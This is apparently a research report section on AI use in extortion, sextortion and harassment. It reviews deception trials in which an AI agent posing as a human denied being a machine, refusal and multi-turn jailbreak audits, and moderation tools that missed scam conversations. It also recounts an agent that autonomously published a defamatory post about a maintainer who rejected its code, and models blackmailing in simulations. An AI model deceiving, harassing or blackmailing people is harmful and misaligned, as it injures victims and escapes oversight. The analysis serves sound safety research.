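In the older form of sextortion, the offender has to talk the victim into sending a picture. The closest experiment to this is a week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues, who also interviewed workers from scam compounds. They told 22 volunteers that they were studying how people form relationships online, and asked them to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each. One partner was a trained member of the university's staff, and the other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that posed as a person. Both followed the same seven-day plan, adapted from scammers' playbooks but kept platonic.

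On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 volunteers installed it for the AI agent and four for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the agent significantly more, and had sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One called the conversation "almost addictive". When the agent forgot a name or introduced itself twice, it blamed forgetfulness, and people accepted the excuse. Some suspected it was a machine and asked, but it denied this.

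A difference of six people is small, and part of it may be because the two partners recommended different apps, one for puzzles and one for productivity. The human partners had six hours of training, whereas compound workers have months of practice and reason to fear failure. Gressel and colleagues therefore regard their human results as a low estimate of what a real syndicate achieves. The safest conclusion is that a 2025 model could keep up a friendly deception for a week with people who were willing to talk.

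The volunteers had to keep talking to the agent, so the trial doesn't show how many strangers would have ignored it on the first day. Installing an app as a favor to a friend is also very different from giving in to an extortionist, possibly for months, and a warm manner doesn't help once the threat has arrived. The experiment therefore helps show how an offender might obtain a compromising picture, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the victim would then pay. Nobody has measured whether an agent that threatens people for weeks would do better or worse than a human extortionist.

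### Whether models agree to help

All of these systems needed a model that would comply. Heiding and colleagues found in 2024 that models never refused to research a target. Most refused to write an email when the user called it phishing, but few refused when the user didn't state the purpose. This is hard to fix because a good phishing email can be word for word the same as an honest invitation.

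By 2025, refusals depended heavily on which company had made the model. Heiding and Lermen sent each of six leading models 40 requests, of four types, for scam messages aimed at older people. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 helped least. Each of the other four, from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, complied with at least one type of request at least 70% of the time. In Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, an investigation linked to the same trial, reporters found that chatbots mostly refused requests that made the intent to defraud plain. Grok, one exception, wrote the email but warned against using it.

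Developers report much higher figures for newer models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) describes tests in seven languages of requests that clearly violate the company's rules. The model avoided giving harmful help 99.53% of the time on the consumer website and 94.67% of the time when software connected to it directly, without the website's added instructions. About one request in 213 therefore succeeded on the website, and one in 19 through the direct connection, which is how agents are usually built. These results exclude the monitoring that Anthropic applies in production. They also combine 16 kinds of misuse, and the card attributes most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against an earlier model to questions about illegal drugs, so the rate for threats and harassment could be better or worse.

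Testers who persist over several messages can get AI products to produce harmful content. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit Technical Brief* (2026) reports on 420 conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, in which Canadian researchers tried over several messages to obtain content in six categories of harm drawn from a Canadian bill. In 145 of them, or 35%, the product eventually produced the harmful content in full. Results differed greatly between products, some of which almost always refused. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) adds that one update to Gemini left its overall failure rate about the same but made some harms easier to obtain and others harder. A refusal rate therefore describes only one version of one product, and an offender can choose a product that fails to refuse.

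Models differ just as widely in tests on related subjects. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for actions such as joining an extremist group. GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. In a late 2025 test published by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, testers posed as troubled teenagers who hinted at planning violence. The data-chart site Voronoi reports that eight of the ten chatbots gave usable help most of the time. Claude refused most often, at 68%, and Perplexity never refused. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, one of the chatbots suggested using a gun on the head of a health insurance company. The Center campaigns for stricter rules, but the differences between products are too large to be explained by its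 choice of questions.

The most relevant experiments test how models respond to requests about stalking. *Privacy concerns raised as Grok AI found to be a stalker's best friend* (Cluley, 2025) describes a test in which reporters from the news site Futurism gave the free version of Grok the names of 33 private people. Grok supplied home addresses in response to very short requests and gave detailed advice on following someone. Anthropic tests its models on conversations in which a simulated user gradually reveals a wish to track somebody. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) reports that the model raises concerns about the user's purpose earlier than its predecessors did. Someone using a people-search service for an honest reason, such as finding a lost relative, may have to answer the same questions as a stalker.

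### When the model acts as an agent

*SafeArena* (2025) measured how often agents that operate websites refuse harmful tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of them when the instructions were direct, while the open-weight model Qwen-2-VL-72B refused hardly any, even when the request contained abusive language. Both models are now old, but the difference between them still matters because an offender can keep using an old open-weight model indefinitely.

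*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often eight models refused harmful tasks at the first request with how often they ended a complete multi-step run by refusing. The two rates differed by about six percentage points on average, with more refusals in the full run for four models and fewer for the other four. A model's first response is therefore a fair guide to whether it will refuse at all, and the results give little support for expecting an agent that accepts a harmful task to refuse partway through as its purpose becomes clearer.

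That guide works only when the first request reveals the harm. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) includes harassment tasks in which the instruction looks like ordinary office work and only the material the agent handles is abusive or threatening. To refuse these tasks, the agent has to judge the material as well as the instruction.

Filters that scan text struggle to catch long deceptions, because the early messages contain nothing abusive. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long conversations modeled on romance-baiting scams and ran them through three companies' moderation tools. None of the tools identified any of the conversations as a scam, and the few they flagged were flagged for harmless remarks. One tool, Meta's Llama Guard 3, did catch 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which are short and threatening. The other two caught none, because their makers designed them to detect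 toxic language rather than fraud.

Extortion threats are presumably more like the tax scam than the romance. If so, refusals and filters should work best at the fourth step of extortion, where the offender applies pressure, and worst at the research and friendly conversation before it. Blocking the threat does less to stop extortion, because the threat takes the least work. An extortionist who has used an agent to find his victims and win their trust can write one threat himself and send it to all of them. A harasser would save less work this way, because threats and insults are most of what he has to write. If he has a model write hundreds of them, the model could refuse any of them and the company could notice any of them.

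In some of the best-known experiments on AI and blackmail, models in simulations were given a goal and access to company email, and they sometimes blackmailed a person on their own initiative. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the company has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behavior. Because nobody asked the models for blackmail, these experiments provide little evidence about offenders who ask a model for help with it.

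Refusal tests also don't show what offenders do after a refusal. Offenders do complain about safeguards, but a tester has no grudge to keep him trying and no account he minds losing. Some offenders will write the message by hand, some will try another company's product, and some will lose interest. With an open-weight model, an offender avoids most refusals and has no company that might notice a pattern, but he has to run the model himself and connect it to working accounts. Researchers with years of training built every system in these experiments. Gressel's team had to add separate components for memory, typing delays and restarting a stalled conversation before their agent could pass for a person. A syndicate with its own programmers can copy that, but nobody seems to have tested whether a rejected suitor could do it in an evening with help from a coding model.

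## What offenders and victims report: forums, company disclosures and complaint data

Nobody has observed a rejected suitor trying to build an AI agent, but many would-be criminals have tried to use AI, and many of them discuss it on public forums. AI companies can also see what their users type, and victims file complaints. The forum posts suggest that AI has changed fairly little, while the companies describe alarming cases and some complaint totals are rising steeply. Much of this apparent disagreement arises because each record covers different people.

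### What offenders tell each other

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words connected with AI. They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 10, 2025. They analysed about 3,200 of these closely, and one of the three read more than 20,000 others.

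Until late 2024, forum sellers advertised chatbots supposedly built for crime, and many members asked for free access, but hardly anyone described doing anything useful with one. If AI had let unskilled people commit crimes that used to need skill, some of them would presumably have boasted about it. People who said they had developed one well-known product admitted that it was just an ordinary model without restrictions. Members who could already program found mainstream assistants helpful, mostly for routine code. Beginners couldn't tell which part of the code was broken and didn't know how to ask the AI to fix it. They also had less need of AI because the forums already supplied ready-made scripts.

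Offenders took up AI where their work already consisted of producing text and pictures in bulk. They used it to run fake social media accounts, fill websites with junk to earn advertising money, and commit frauds that simulate romance or sexual interest. Some of these fraudsters wanted to talk to more people at once, and others wanted to make a few conversations more convincing. One seller of fake intimacy claimed to reassure doubtful customers with a cloned voice and, in rare cases, a faked live video call. Extortionists need the same skills to find people and win their trust.

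The same sellers also complained about crowding. They said customers had grown suspicious of automated chat, and some had left for chatbots openly sold as companions. One member guessed that if 5,000 people on the forum copied a scheme built on an AI-generated model, 4,995 would fail. Another advised a colleague who worked with a real woman to advertise that she was real and charge more. So at least some offenders believe that cheap tools have used up the supply of willing victims, as the fishing model predicts. This evidence is about fake intimacy, though, and people can leave a dull conversation more easily than they can ignore a threat.

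Forum posts are also the best available evidence of how offenders experience safeguards. Members used to swap tricks for getting mainstream models to ignore their restrictions. After late 2024 they complained that working tricks were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many turned to open-weight models, which no company can correct after release, but found them slower, worse and demanding to run. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards hold back offenders who want to work at scale, even though determined users get around them.

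This can be true even though persistent testers in the Canadian test often got harmful content out of AI products. Someone running a fraud needs the model to produce usable output every day, while a tester only needs to succeed once.

A second piece of evidence on safeguards is weaker. In 2023 one forum member offered to turn a photograph of any woman into a nude for $1, or 90 photographs for $75. Hughes and colleagues reason that people pay for such a service only if they can't easily do it themselves, and they suggest tracking its price to measure how well safeguards work. The price would be worth tracking, but one advertisement doesn't show that refusals created the market, because in 2023 most people lacked the technical skill to make these images whether or not a company refused to help. The episode with Grok is better evidence, because such images multiplied once a mainstream product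 made them free and easy to make.

The researchers later extended their collection to July 10, 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads. They found that from January on, forum members had adopted AI coding on a large scale, as ordinary programmers had, and that they favoured Claude. Most used AI coding to write the everyday software that any business needs, legal or not. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results, and many people who finished a project couldn't make money from it. Attempts to get around safeguards had become more elaborate. Members had hardly mentioned using agents to run a criminal business before, but some now discussed using them, mostly for routine administrative work and operating fake accounts.

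AI had therefore become much more common among these offenders by the middle of 2026, but it still mostly helped those who already had skills. The update can't support much more than that, because the researchers read only 575 threads for it, and a language model set to look for talk of AI-assisted coding picked 548 of them. They had found with the earlier sample that choosing threads this way gives a misleading picture of what members mostly do, so the update is decent evidence about coding but poor evidence about harassment.

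Open forums also leave out the more serious groups, which meet in private, and an offender with a profitable method has good reason to keep it quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that somebody on these forums usually ends up selling whatever works, so a real breakthrough should have produced a market in tools or guides. That is a good argument about people who want money, but a man who wants to frighten his former partner has nothing to sell and no reason to join a forum. The researchers consider harassment more urgent than traditional cybercrime, and think that social networks and mainstream tools make most of it possible.

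### What AI companies catch

An AI company can read an offender's conversation with its model, so it can tell which parts of a crime the model carried out. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) opens with the case of someone who used its coding agent to steal data and extort the owners. According to OODAloop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, the offender hit at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) adds that Claude analysed the stolen financial records to set the ransom, then wrote alarming ransom notes to display on the victims' screens.

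The victims were organisations, but the case bears on individuals because the offender had the model decide how much to demand and write the threats. Insiders from the scam compounds had called that stage too important to leave to a machine, and it is also where safeguards ought to work best. Agents have become far more capable since the summer of 2025, so an offender could delegate at least this much today.

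Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The Verge that one person could now do what once took a team. Klein was talking about sophisticated offenders, so his account fits the forum posts better than the headlines did. In both, AI increases the abilities of people who already have some. The saving in labour could matter even more to a competent extortionist who targets private individuals, because each victim pays so little.

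A case like this doesn't show how common such crimes are. A company sees only its own users and chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders generally can't inspect the data. Hughes and colleagues warn that security firms have an incentive to present small experiments as major trends. They also mention that outside commentators criticized a later Anthropic report on espionage, pointing to a high rate of failure.

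Company reports probably also miss much abuse. None of the six case studies that open Anthropic's report concerns the harassment of a private person. Such cases may be rare, or a team that focuses on organised criminals may not be looking for them. Someone who asks for thirty unpleasant messages a day can also be harder to spot than someone who breaks into 17 organisations, because the requests can resemble those of a novelist or a customer with a grievance. Harassers who use open-weight models don't appear in these reports.

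### What victims tell the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from the public, mostly Americans. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion complaints | 48,223 | 86,415 | 89,129 |
| Harassment and stalking complaints | 9,587 | 11,672 | 21,557 |
| Threats of violence complaints | 1,697 | 1,360 | 4,826 |
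| Reported losses to extortion | $74.8 million | $143.2 million | $122.5 million |

Extortion complaints to the FBI rose by 79% in 2024 but by only 3% in 2025. Complaints of all kinds rose by about 17% in 2025, from 859,532 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*) to just over a million. Even the 3% rise in extortion, 2,714 complaints, may come from a change in how the FBI classifies complaints. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, and through 2024 "crimes against children" was one of those types, with 4,472 complaints in its last year. In 2025 the FBI made it a label that can be added to any type, so those complaints are now counted under other types, possibly including extortion.

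The same change can't explain why harassment complaints rose by 85%, because people under 20 filed only 1,827 of the 21,557. The figures don't show whether more people were harassed, more victims learned that they could complain to the FBI, or analysts sorted complaints differently.

If easily produced threats were already widespread in the country, extortion attempts should be growing several times faster than payments. From 2023 to 2025 complaints rose by 85% and losses by 64%, so complaints did grow faster, but by a much smaller margin. Complaints are a poor measure of attempts, because people who recognise and delete a bulk threat seldom report it. Losses are erratic too. People over 60 filed 28% fewer extortion complaints in 2025 than in 2024 but reported losing more than twice as much, so a fairly small number of large payments can move the total.

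The FBI also received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025. Dividing the losses by the number of submissions gives an average of about $115 for people under 20, $330 for people in their twenties and $2,433 for people over 60. This supports the idea that what a victim pays depends mostly on what she has. It also shows how badly money measures the harm, because teenagers lose the least and some of them have died. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts at least three dozen American boys who took their own lives after financial sextortion. (NCMEC is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that receives reports of child sexual exploitation through its CyberTipline.)

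The FBI's 2025 report counts 1,764 extortion complaints that mention AI, or 2% of all extortion complaints, and 763 harassment and stalking complaints that do, or 3.5%. Even if all 763 were additional to the 2024 level, they would account for less than 8% of the rise in harassment complaints. These counts may be too high because they include any complaint that refers to AI, even if the victim only suspects its use. They are more likely too low, because a woman who receives a nude picture she never posed for knows it is fake, but someone who receives a threatening text can't tell from the text whether AI wrote it.

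The FBI makes a similar point about investment fraud. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses, and the FBI takes the gap as proof that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because the other scammers may not have used AI. But organised groups in Southeast Asia run most of the cryptocurrency scams that dominate this category, and in the interviews, compound workers describe ChatGPT as an everyday tool. Only 6% of investment complaints mentioned AI, so complaints seem to miss most of the AI use in this large category of crime. Extortionists need less conversation than these scammers, so the share that goes unnoticed may be smaller for them.

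### Reports about children

The figures on children show most clearly that reports can grow faster than the offence. NCMEC received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, up from more than 36,000 the year before (NCMEC, 2026). Most came from technology companies, which an American law, the REPORT Act, has required since 2024 to report online enticement, the wider category that includes sextortion. Enticement reports rose by 158% in 2025. NCMEC attributes part of that rise to the law, which probably also explains some of the increase in financial sextortion reports. But offenders now move conversations to encrypted apps sooner, and some of those apps report little or nothing to NCMEC, so a growing share of the crime may be going unreported.

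NCMEC says the usual case is still the older kind, in which an offender with a fake account persuades a teenage boy to send a real picture and immediately demands money. This offence sped up before capable agents existed. Fallon McNulty of NCMEC said in Axios' *AI's darkest turn* (2025) that staff noticed the change in late 2023, and that contact had previously lasted days or even years. A fixed script and a quick demand could explain the faster pace without any AI.

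NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* describes cases in which a child refused to send a picture, so the offender fabricated one with AI and used it to blackmail the child for more. This takes away much of the protection that refusing used to give. NCMEC also identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-made abuse images in 2024 and 2025, and in many of those cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

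The press has reported much larger numbers. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) says that reports connected with generative AI rose from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. The total for all of 2025 was 1.5 million. Most of these did not involve offenders using AI. Amazon scanned pictures from the public web before training its models on them, and filed 1,098,047 reports of possible abuse material. After its staff checked them, Amazon withdrew 99.6% as false alarms, leaving 4,376. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* notes that nearly 80% of the AI reports from the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated abuse material.

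Excluding Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain. About 7,000 of them concern people who made or possessed AI-generated abuse images, and another 30,000 concern attempts to make them. In about 145,000, users had put existing abuse material into an AI tool without written instructions, and more than 133,000 contain too little information to tell how anyone used AI. The reports also undercount AI-generated material. NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in reports from 2023 to 2025, but the companies that sent them had marked only about 11,000 as AI-generated.

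The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, has published two very different growth rates for AI-generated material in 2025. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a 14% increase in realistic AI-generated images and videos, to 8,029. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports containing such material, which rose from 193 to 491. These were about one in 635 of the 311,610 reports of abuse material that the charity confirmed that year, according to IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*.

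The IWF and the helpline Childline also run Report Remove, a service for under-18s who want sexual images of themselves taken down. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* says that 420 reports in the first half of 2026 involved pictures that the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. This category relies on the child's account and includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI. Unlike company reports made under a new law, these reports come from victims, and they are arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. A headline listed alongside IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* says that British sextortion reports for half of 2026 exceeded the total for 2025.

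An American reporting law can't explain the increase in Britain, but publicity could explain part of it, because children who hear about a helpline are more likely to use it. Some of the growth in sextortion is probably still real, since it appears in two countries and through several channels, but these figures can't show how much of it AI has caused.

### Why the records disagree

The records conflict less when they are compared on the same question. The forum posts and Anthropic's case both suggest that AI mostly strengthens offenders who are already competent. The rising complaint totals don't contradict this, because they cover abuse by any means and only a small share of the complaints mention AI.

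The forum study found almost no talk of agents running extortion, while Anthropic found one agent helping to extort 17 organisations. Both findings can be true because the study estimates how widely offenders have adopted a tool, while the harm to victims also depends on how much each adopter does with it. A few very active offenders with agents could do a great deal of harm, as a few very active users did with Grok, even while forum users complain that AI is overrated.

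None of these records show a former partner's use of AI. Suppose he has an ordinary chatbot write abusive messages every night. He doesn't post on crime forums. The AI company may refuse his requests or close his account, but it is unlikely to write a report about him. His victim knows who is behind the messages, so if she complains she will name him and not his software, and she may go to the local police rather than the FBI. Current and former partners commit much of the abuse, so the records are weakest for a large share of victims.

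Victim surveys can avoid part of this problem because a random sample includes people who never complained, so the results don't depend on reporting laws or on how well known a helpline is. Most respondents couldn't know whether the offender used AI, so it would be more useful to ask how many messages they received, how many weeks the campaign lasted, whether they knew the offender, and whether the threats contained details about their lives. If agents are having the effects that the economics predicts, campaigns should be getting longer, and people extortionists would once have ignored should be receiving personalized threats.

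## Documented cases of agents and chatbots used against named people

Until surveys cover such questions, individual cases give the closest view of what AI does in a campaign against one person. From court records and victims' accounts, we can see which of the five steps of the offence software carried out. The best-documented case is also the strangest, because nobody may have wanted the attack.

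### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. AI tools had flooded the maintainers with poor proposals for changes, so they had begun to require that a human who understood the code take responsibility for each one. In February 2026 an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh turned it down because the account belonged to an AI agent. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that week in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh's "prejudice".

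The note borrows its title from Shambaugh's own account, which runs to four posts. AI Incident Database's *Report 6870* (2026) reprints the first of them, and it shows how little of the work a person did:

1. Find a person. Nobody picked Shambaugh out. He became the target by rejecting the code.
2. Learn about him. The agent searched his past contributions and then the wider web for personal information. It assembled a story in which he was a hypocrite, and some of the details were invented.
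3. Make contact. It posted the link in the public discussion of the code.
4. Apply pressure. The post, about 1,100 words long, put his decision down to insecurity and fear of competition. A second post described the dispute as a war.
5. Collect. The payoff would have been the acceptance of the code, and the agent never got it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to include whoever had written it.

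This was closer to harassment than to extortion, because the agent published everything at once and left Shambaugh nothing to buy.

Nothing interrupted the attack while it was under way. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers, so no company could switch it off. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online and kept proposing changes to other projects. The account became inactive only after the person running it came forward and Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down.

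### Whether anyone ordered the attack

A reader showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's public activity, and he plotted it. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the attack came 8 hours into this 59-hour run, which also included the rejected proposal and the apology.

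The operator then published an anonymous account describing the agent as a social experiment to see whether AI could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs, blog about its work and handle replies itself, and claimed to have sent it little more than five-to-ten-word messages. By this account, the operator did not order the attack or read it beforehand, and responded to the bad publicity by telling the agent to act more professionally.

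The operator also released the agent's personality file, a page of plain English loaded at the start of each session. It tells the agent to hold strong opinions, stand its ground when it is right and defend free speech. It also forbids being an "asshole" or leaking private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contains no instruction to harm anyone and none of the elaborate tricks that people use to defeat a model's safeguards.

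He puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. If the agent did act on its own, he can't tell how the file became so combative. The operator may have written it that way, since lines such as "Your a scientific programming God!" contain very human mistakes. But the software also lets an agent rewrite its own file, and other lines read as if an AI wrote them.

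The 59-hour run is strong evidence against a human impostor. It is much weaker evidence on whether the operator ordered the attack, because the operator could message the agent throughout and could have given the order at hour eight. The evidence that nobody gave such an order is more indirect. The agent attacked no one else and soon apologized, which is odd behavior for a troll's tool, and an argument over a charting library seemed unlikely to become famous. These are decent reasons to favor Shambaugh's view, but a reader could reasonably put the chance of a directed attack well above 20%.

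Nearly everything known about the operator's conduct comes from the operator. The personality file appeared in both the operator's post and the agent's, and the copies largely match, but this is weak corroboration because the operator could publish through the agent's blog. The operator's denial includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is presumably missing a "not". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology, which begins with "if", and notes that nobody has explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

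Other programmers were harsher on the operator, who blamed some of the file's combative lines on changes made after the agent joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but could not tell when they had appeared. A commenter on Hacker News thought this sounded like an excuse made up afterwards, since anyone running a real experiment would have kept track. Another argued that the operator would gladly have taken credit for a well-behaved agent. A third replied that fear of a mob is a good enough reason to stay anonymous, which is true, but the story is still just as hard to check. One of Shambaugh's readers found the attack too different in tone from the agent's other posts and suspected that a person was playing a character through it. A reader commenting on Schneier's blog post about the incident, *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without having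 seen its instructions.

Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT or Claude would refuse to write such an attack if asked on their websites. One of his critics answered that a malicious operator wouldn't have asked for an attack, only for an emotional reply to discrimination. This seems right, so the case is weak evidence about whether chatbots refuse to write attacks, whoever was behind it.

### Men who meant to do it

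James Florence, a computer professional in Plymouth, Massachusetts, admitted in court to stalking women he knew, including relatives and close friends. He used 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms between 2008 and 2024, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025).

He carried out the first two steps himself, by stealing photographs and getting into the women's accounts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), he then built at least three chatbots between September 2023 and July 2024 that posed as one of the women, called Victim 1 in the records. He supplied them with her personal and professional details, and if a stranger asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real address and invite him over. He had placed an advertisement for casual sex in her name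 in 2017, but the chatbots could also talk to strangers at any hour. They were not AI agents in the sense used here, since they apparently only answered people who opened a conversation.

Strangers also applied much of the pressure. Some threatened to send doctored pictures of Victim 1 to her coworkers or students unless she made sexual images for them. Florence had in effect recruited extortionists without paying them. However, the threats described in the court record followed pictures he had posted by February 2023, months before the first chatbot, and prosecutors did not trace any particular message to a chatbot. He had also carried on his harassment without chatbots for 15 years. The chatbots probably made things worse for Victim 1, but we can't tell from the record by how much.

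Federal agents searched his home and arrested him in September 2024, and he has been in custody since. The abuse continued after his arrest because strangers who had found the material kept sending threats. Twitter refused a request to remove a fake account in another victim's name, and the account was still public in February 2025.

In September 2026 a court sentenced James Strahler of Ohio to 15 years. He was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, describes a woman who reported that she and her mother had received 31 calls and texts in nine days, including threats of sexual assault and fabricated pictures of her having sex with male relatives. Anyone could make that many calls and texts by hand, so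 the software's contribution was the pictures. Local police charged Strahler in January 2025, but he continued after his release. They charged him again in April, he posted a $50,000 bond, and in June more women came forward. The FBI took over only after that.

Brett Dadig of Pennsylvania used ChatGPT as a confidant, which falls outside the five steps. He did the stalking himself, meeting most of his victims at gyms, following some of them from work, turning up at their homes and threatening them on his podcast. According to Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the ‘Haters,’ Indictment Says* (2025), he called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend", and prosecutors alleged that it had encouraged him to keep podcasting and to visit more gyms to find women. He pleaded guilty to 11 counts in March 2026, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident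 Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). He was sentenced to nearly four years in prison, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026). Two of the 11 women already had protection orders, which he violated.

If the chatbot did encourage Dadig, it may have affected what criminologists call the decision to become involved, by making it easier for him to keep seeing himself as the wronged party. But the claim comes from Dadig, and his threats to break women's jaws give him a reason to say that someone agreed with him.

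In another case involving ChatGPT, *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports that Darren Zhou, a former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida, pleaded guilty in August 2026. According to court documents cited in *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (CNN Chile, 2026), Zhou had used ChatGPT to plan the murder of his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. This is the only one of these cases in which an AI company is known to have acted as a capable guardian. OpenAI could do so because Zhou disclosed his plans to a single commercial service. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, and by the operator's own account no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

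### The debtor in Moscow

In October 2026, Russian media reported on a 32-year-old Moscow woman who had fallen behind on her loans and was considering bankruptcy. According to *ИИ раздел должницу за просроченный кредит* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, people who introduced themselves as debt collectors began sending her AI-made nude pictures with her face every day, each time demanding money. She went to the police.

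Antipov acknowledges that the story rests on a single post on Telegram, a messaging service. Nobody has identified the senders or established whether they worked for her creditors, where they got her photograph, or how much they wanted. No official has confirmed an investigation, and there is no sign that an AI agent chose her or wrote the messages.

Earlier Russian cases are better established. In June 2025 collectors in Orenburg threatened a woman with a generated video in which her daughter appeared to offer sexual services, over debts of 100,000 rubles. She complained to the bailiffs, who supervise debt collectors in Russia, and a court fined the company 300,000 rubles. In January 2026 the Interior Ministry warned about people making such threats while posing as collectors. If the method spreads, these impostors are the more worrying group because, unlike the Orenburg company, they have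 no regulator or fixed address to which a victim can complain.

The table puts the four men's and women's cases with the most detail beside the Moscow report.

| Target | Find | Learn | Contact | Pressure | Collect | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh | Chance | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent, without success | He held firm; the agent went quiet later |
| Florence's Victim 1 | Person | Person | Person, then also chatbots | Person and strangers | Strangers demanded images | Arrest, but only for Florence |
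| Strahler's victims | Person | Person | Apparently a person | Person, with AI-made pictures | Not known | Federal arrest, after local charges failed |
| Dadig's victims | Person | Person | Person | Person | No demand reported | Arrest, after protection orders failed |
| Moscow debtor | Not known | Not known | Not known | AI-made pictures | Demands; result not known | Not known |

### Harm that nobody intended

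Routine activity theory starts with a likely offender. If Shambaugh's favored explanation is correct, his case had none, because the operator wanted a productive programmer and the agent was following instructions in a file to have opinions and not back down. Campedelli's "crime by AI" is the closest fit, but it is doubtful that this was a crime, because the federal cyberstalking statute that Florence admitted violating requires an intent to harass, intimidate or do something worse.

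Shambaugh argues that it matters little who intended the attack, because personalized defamation is now cheap and hard to trace either way. That is true for the victim, but intent matters a good deal for prevention. Making harassment harder or riskier can deter someone who is considering it, but not an operator who never thought of attacking anyone. This operator chose to let an agent publish under its own name without reading what it wrote. Greater risk could change that choice too, but only if people who run agents expect to answer for what those agents do.

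Because an agent's attack may be an accident, someone who ordered one could tell the same story as MJ Rathbun's operator, and it would be hard to disprove without records of the instructions. "The agent did it" is a new excuse of the kind that Clarke wanted to remove. The operator claimed not to know why the agent had "decided" to write the post. The agent wrote a muddled comment arguing that a boss who corrects a subordinate only afterwards bears less responsibility. Shambaugh advises readers not to take the comment too seriously. Dadig similarly claimed that ChatGPT had urged him on, as Ward reports in *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior*. The judge nevertheless called his conduct "inexcusable".

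The victim has to deal with the damage, whoever is to blame. Shambaugh was about as well prepared as anyone could be. He knew that the post's author was an agent, not an obsessive who might come to his house. He had removed his details from sites that sell personal information, and he could spend hours that same day writing a reply. Even so, he estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its post and not to his. The technology site Ars Technica then published a story about the affair with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him, and later withdrew the article.

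The estimate of a quarter is an impression, and some of those commenters may simply have believed that good code should be accepted from anyone. Shambaugh called the attack ineffectual in his first post and effective in his next, and a few days later he wrote that his reply had worked for now. An attack on someone without a blog or a sympathetic profession would probably have reached far fewer people, but those readers would have had only one side of the story.

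### How cases come to light

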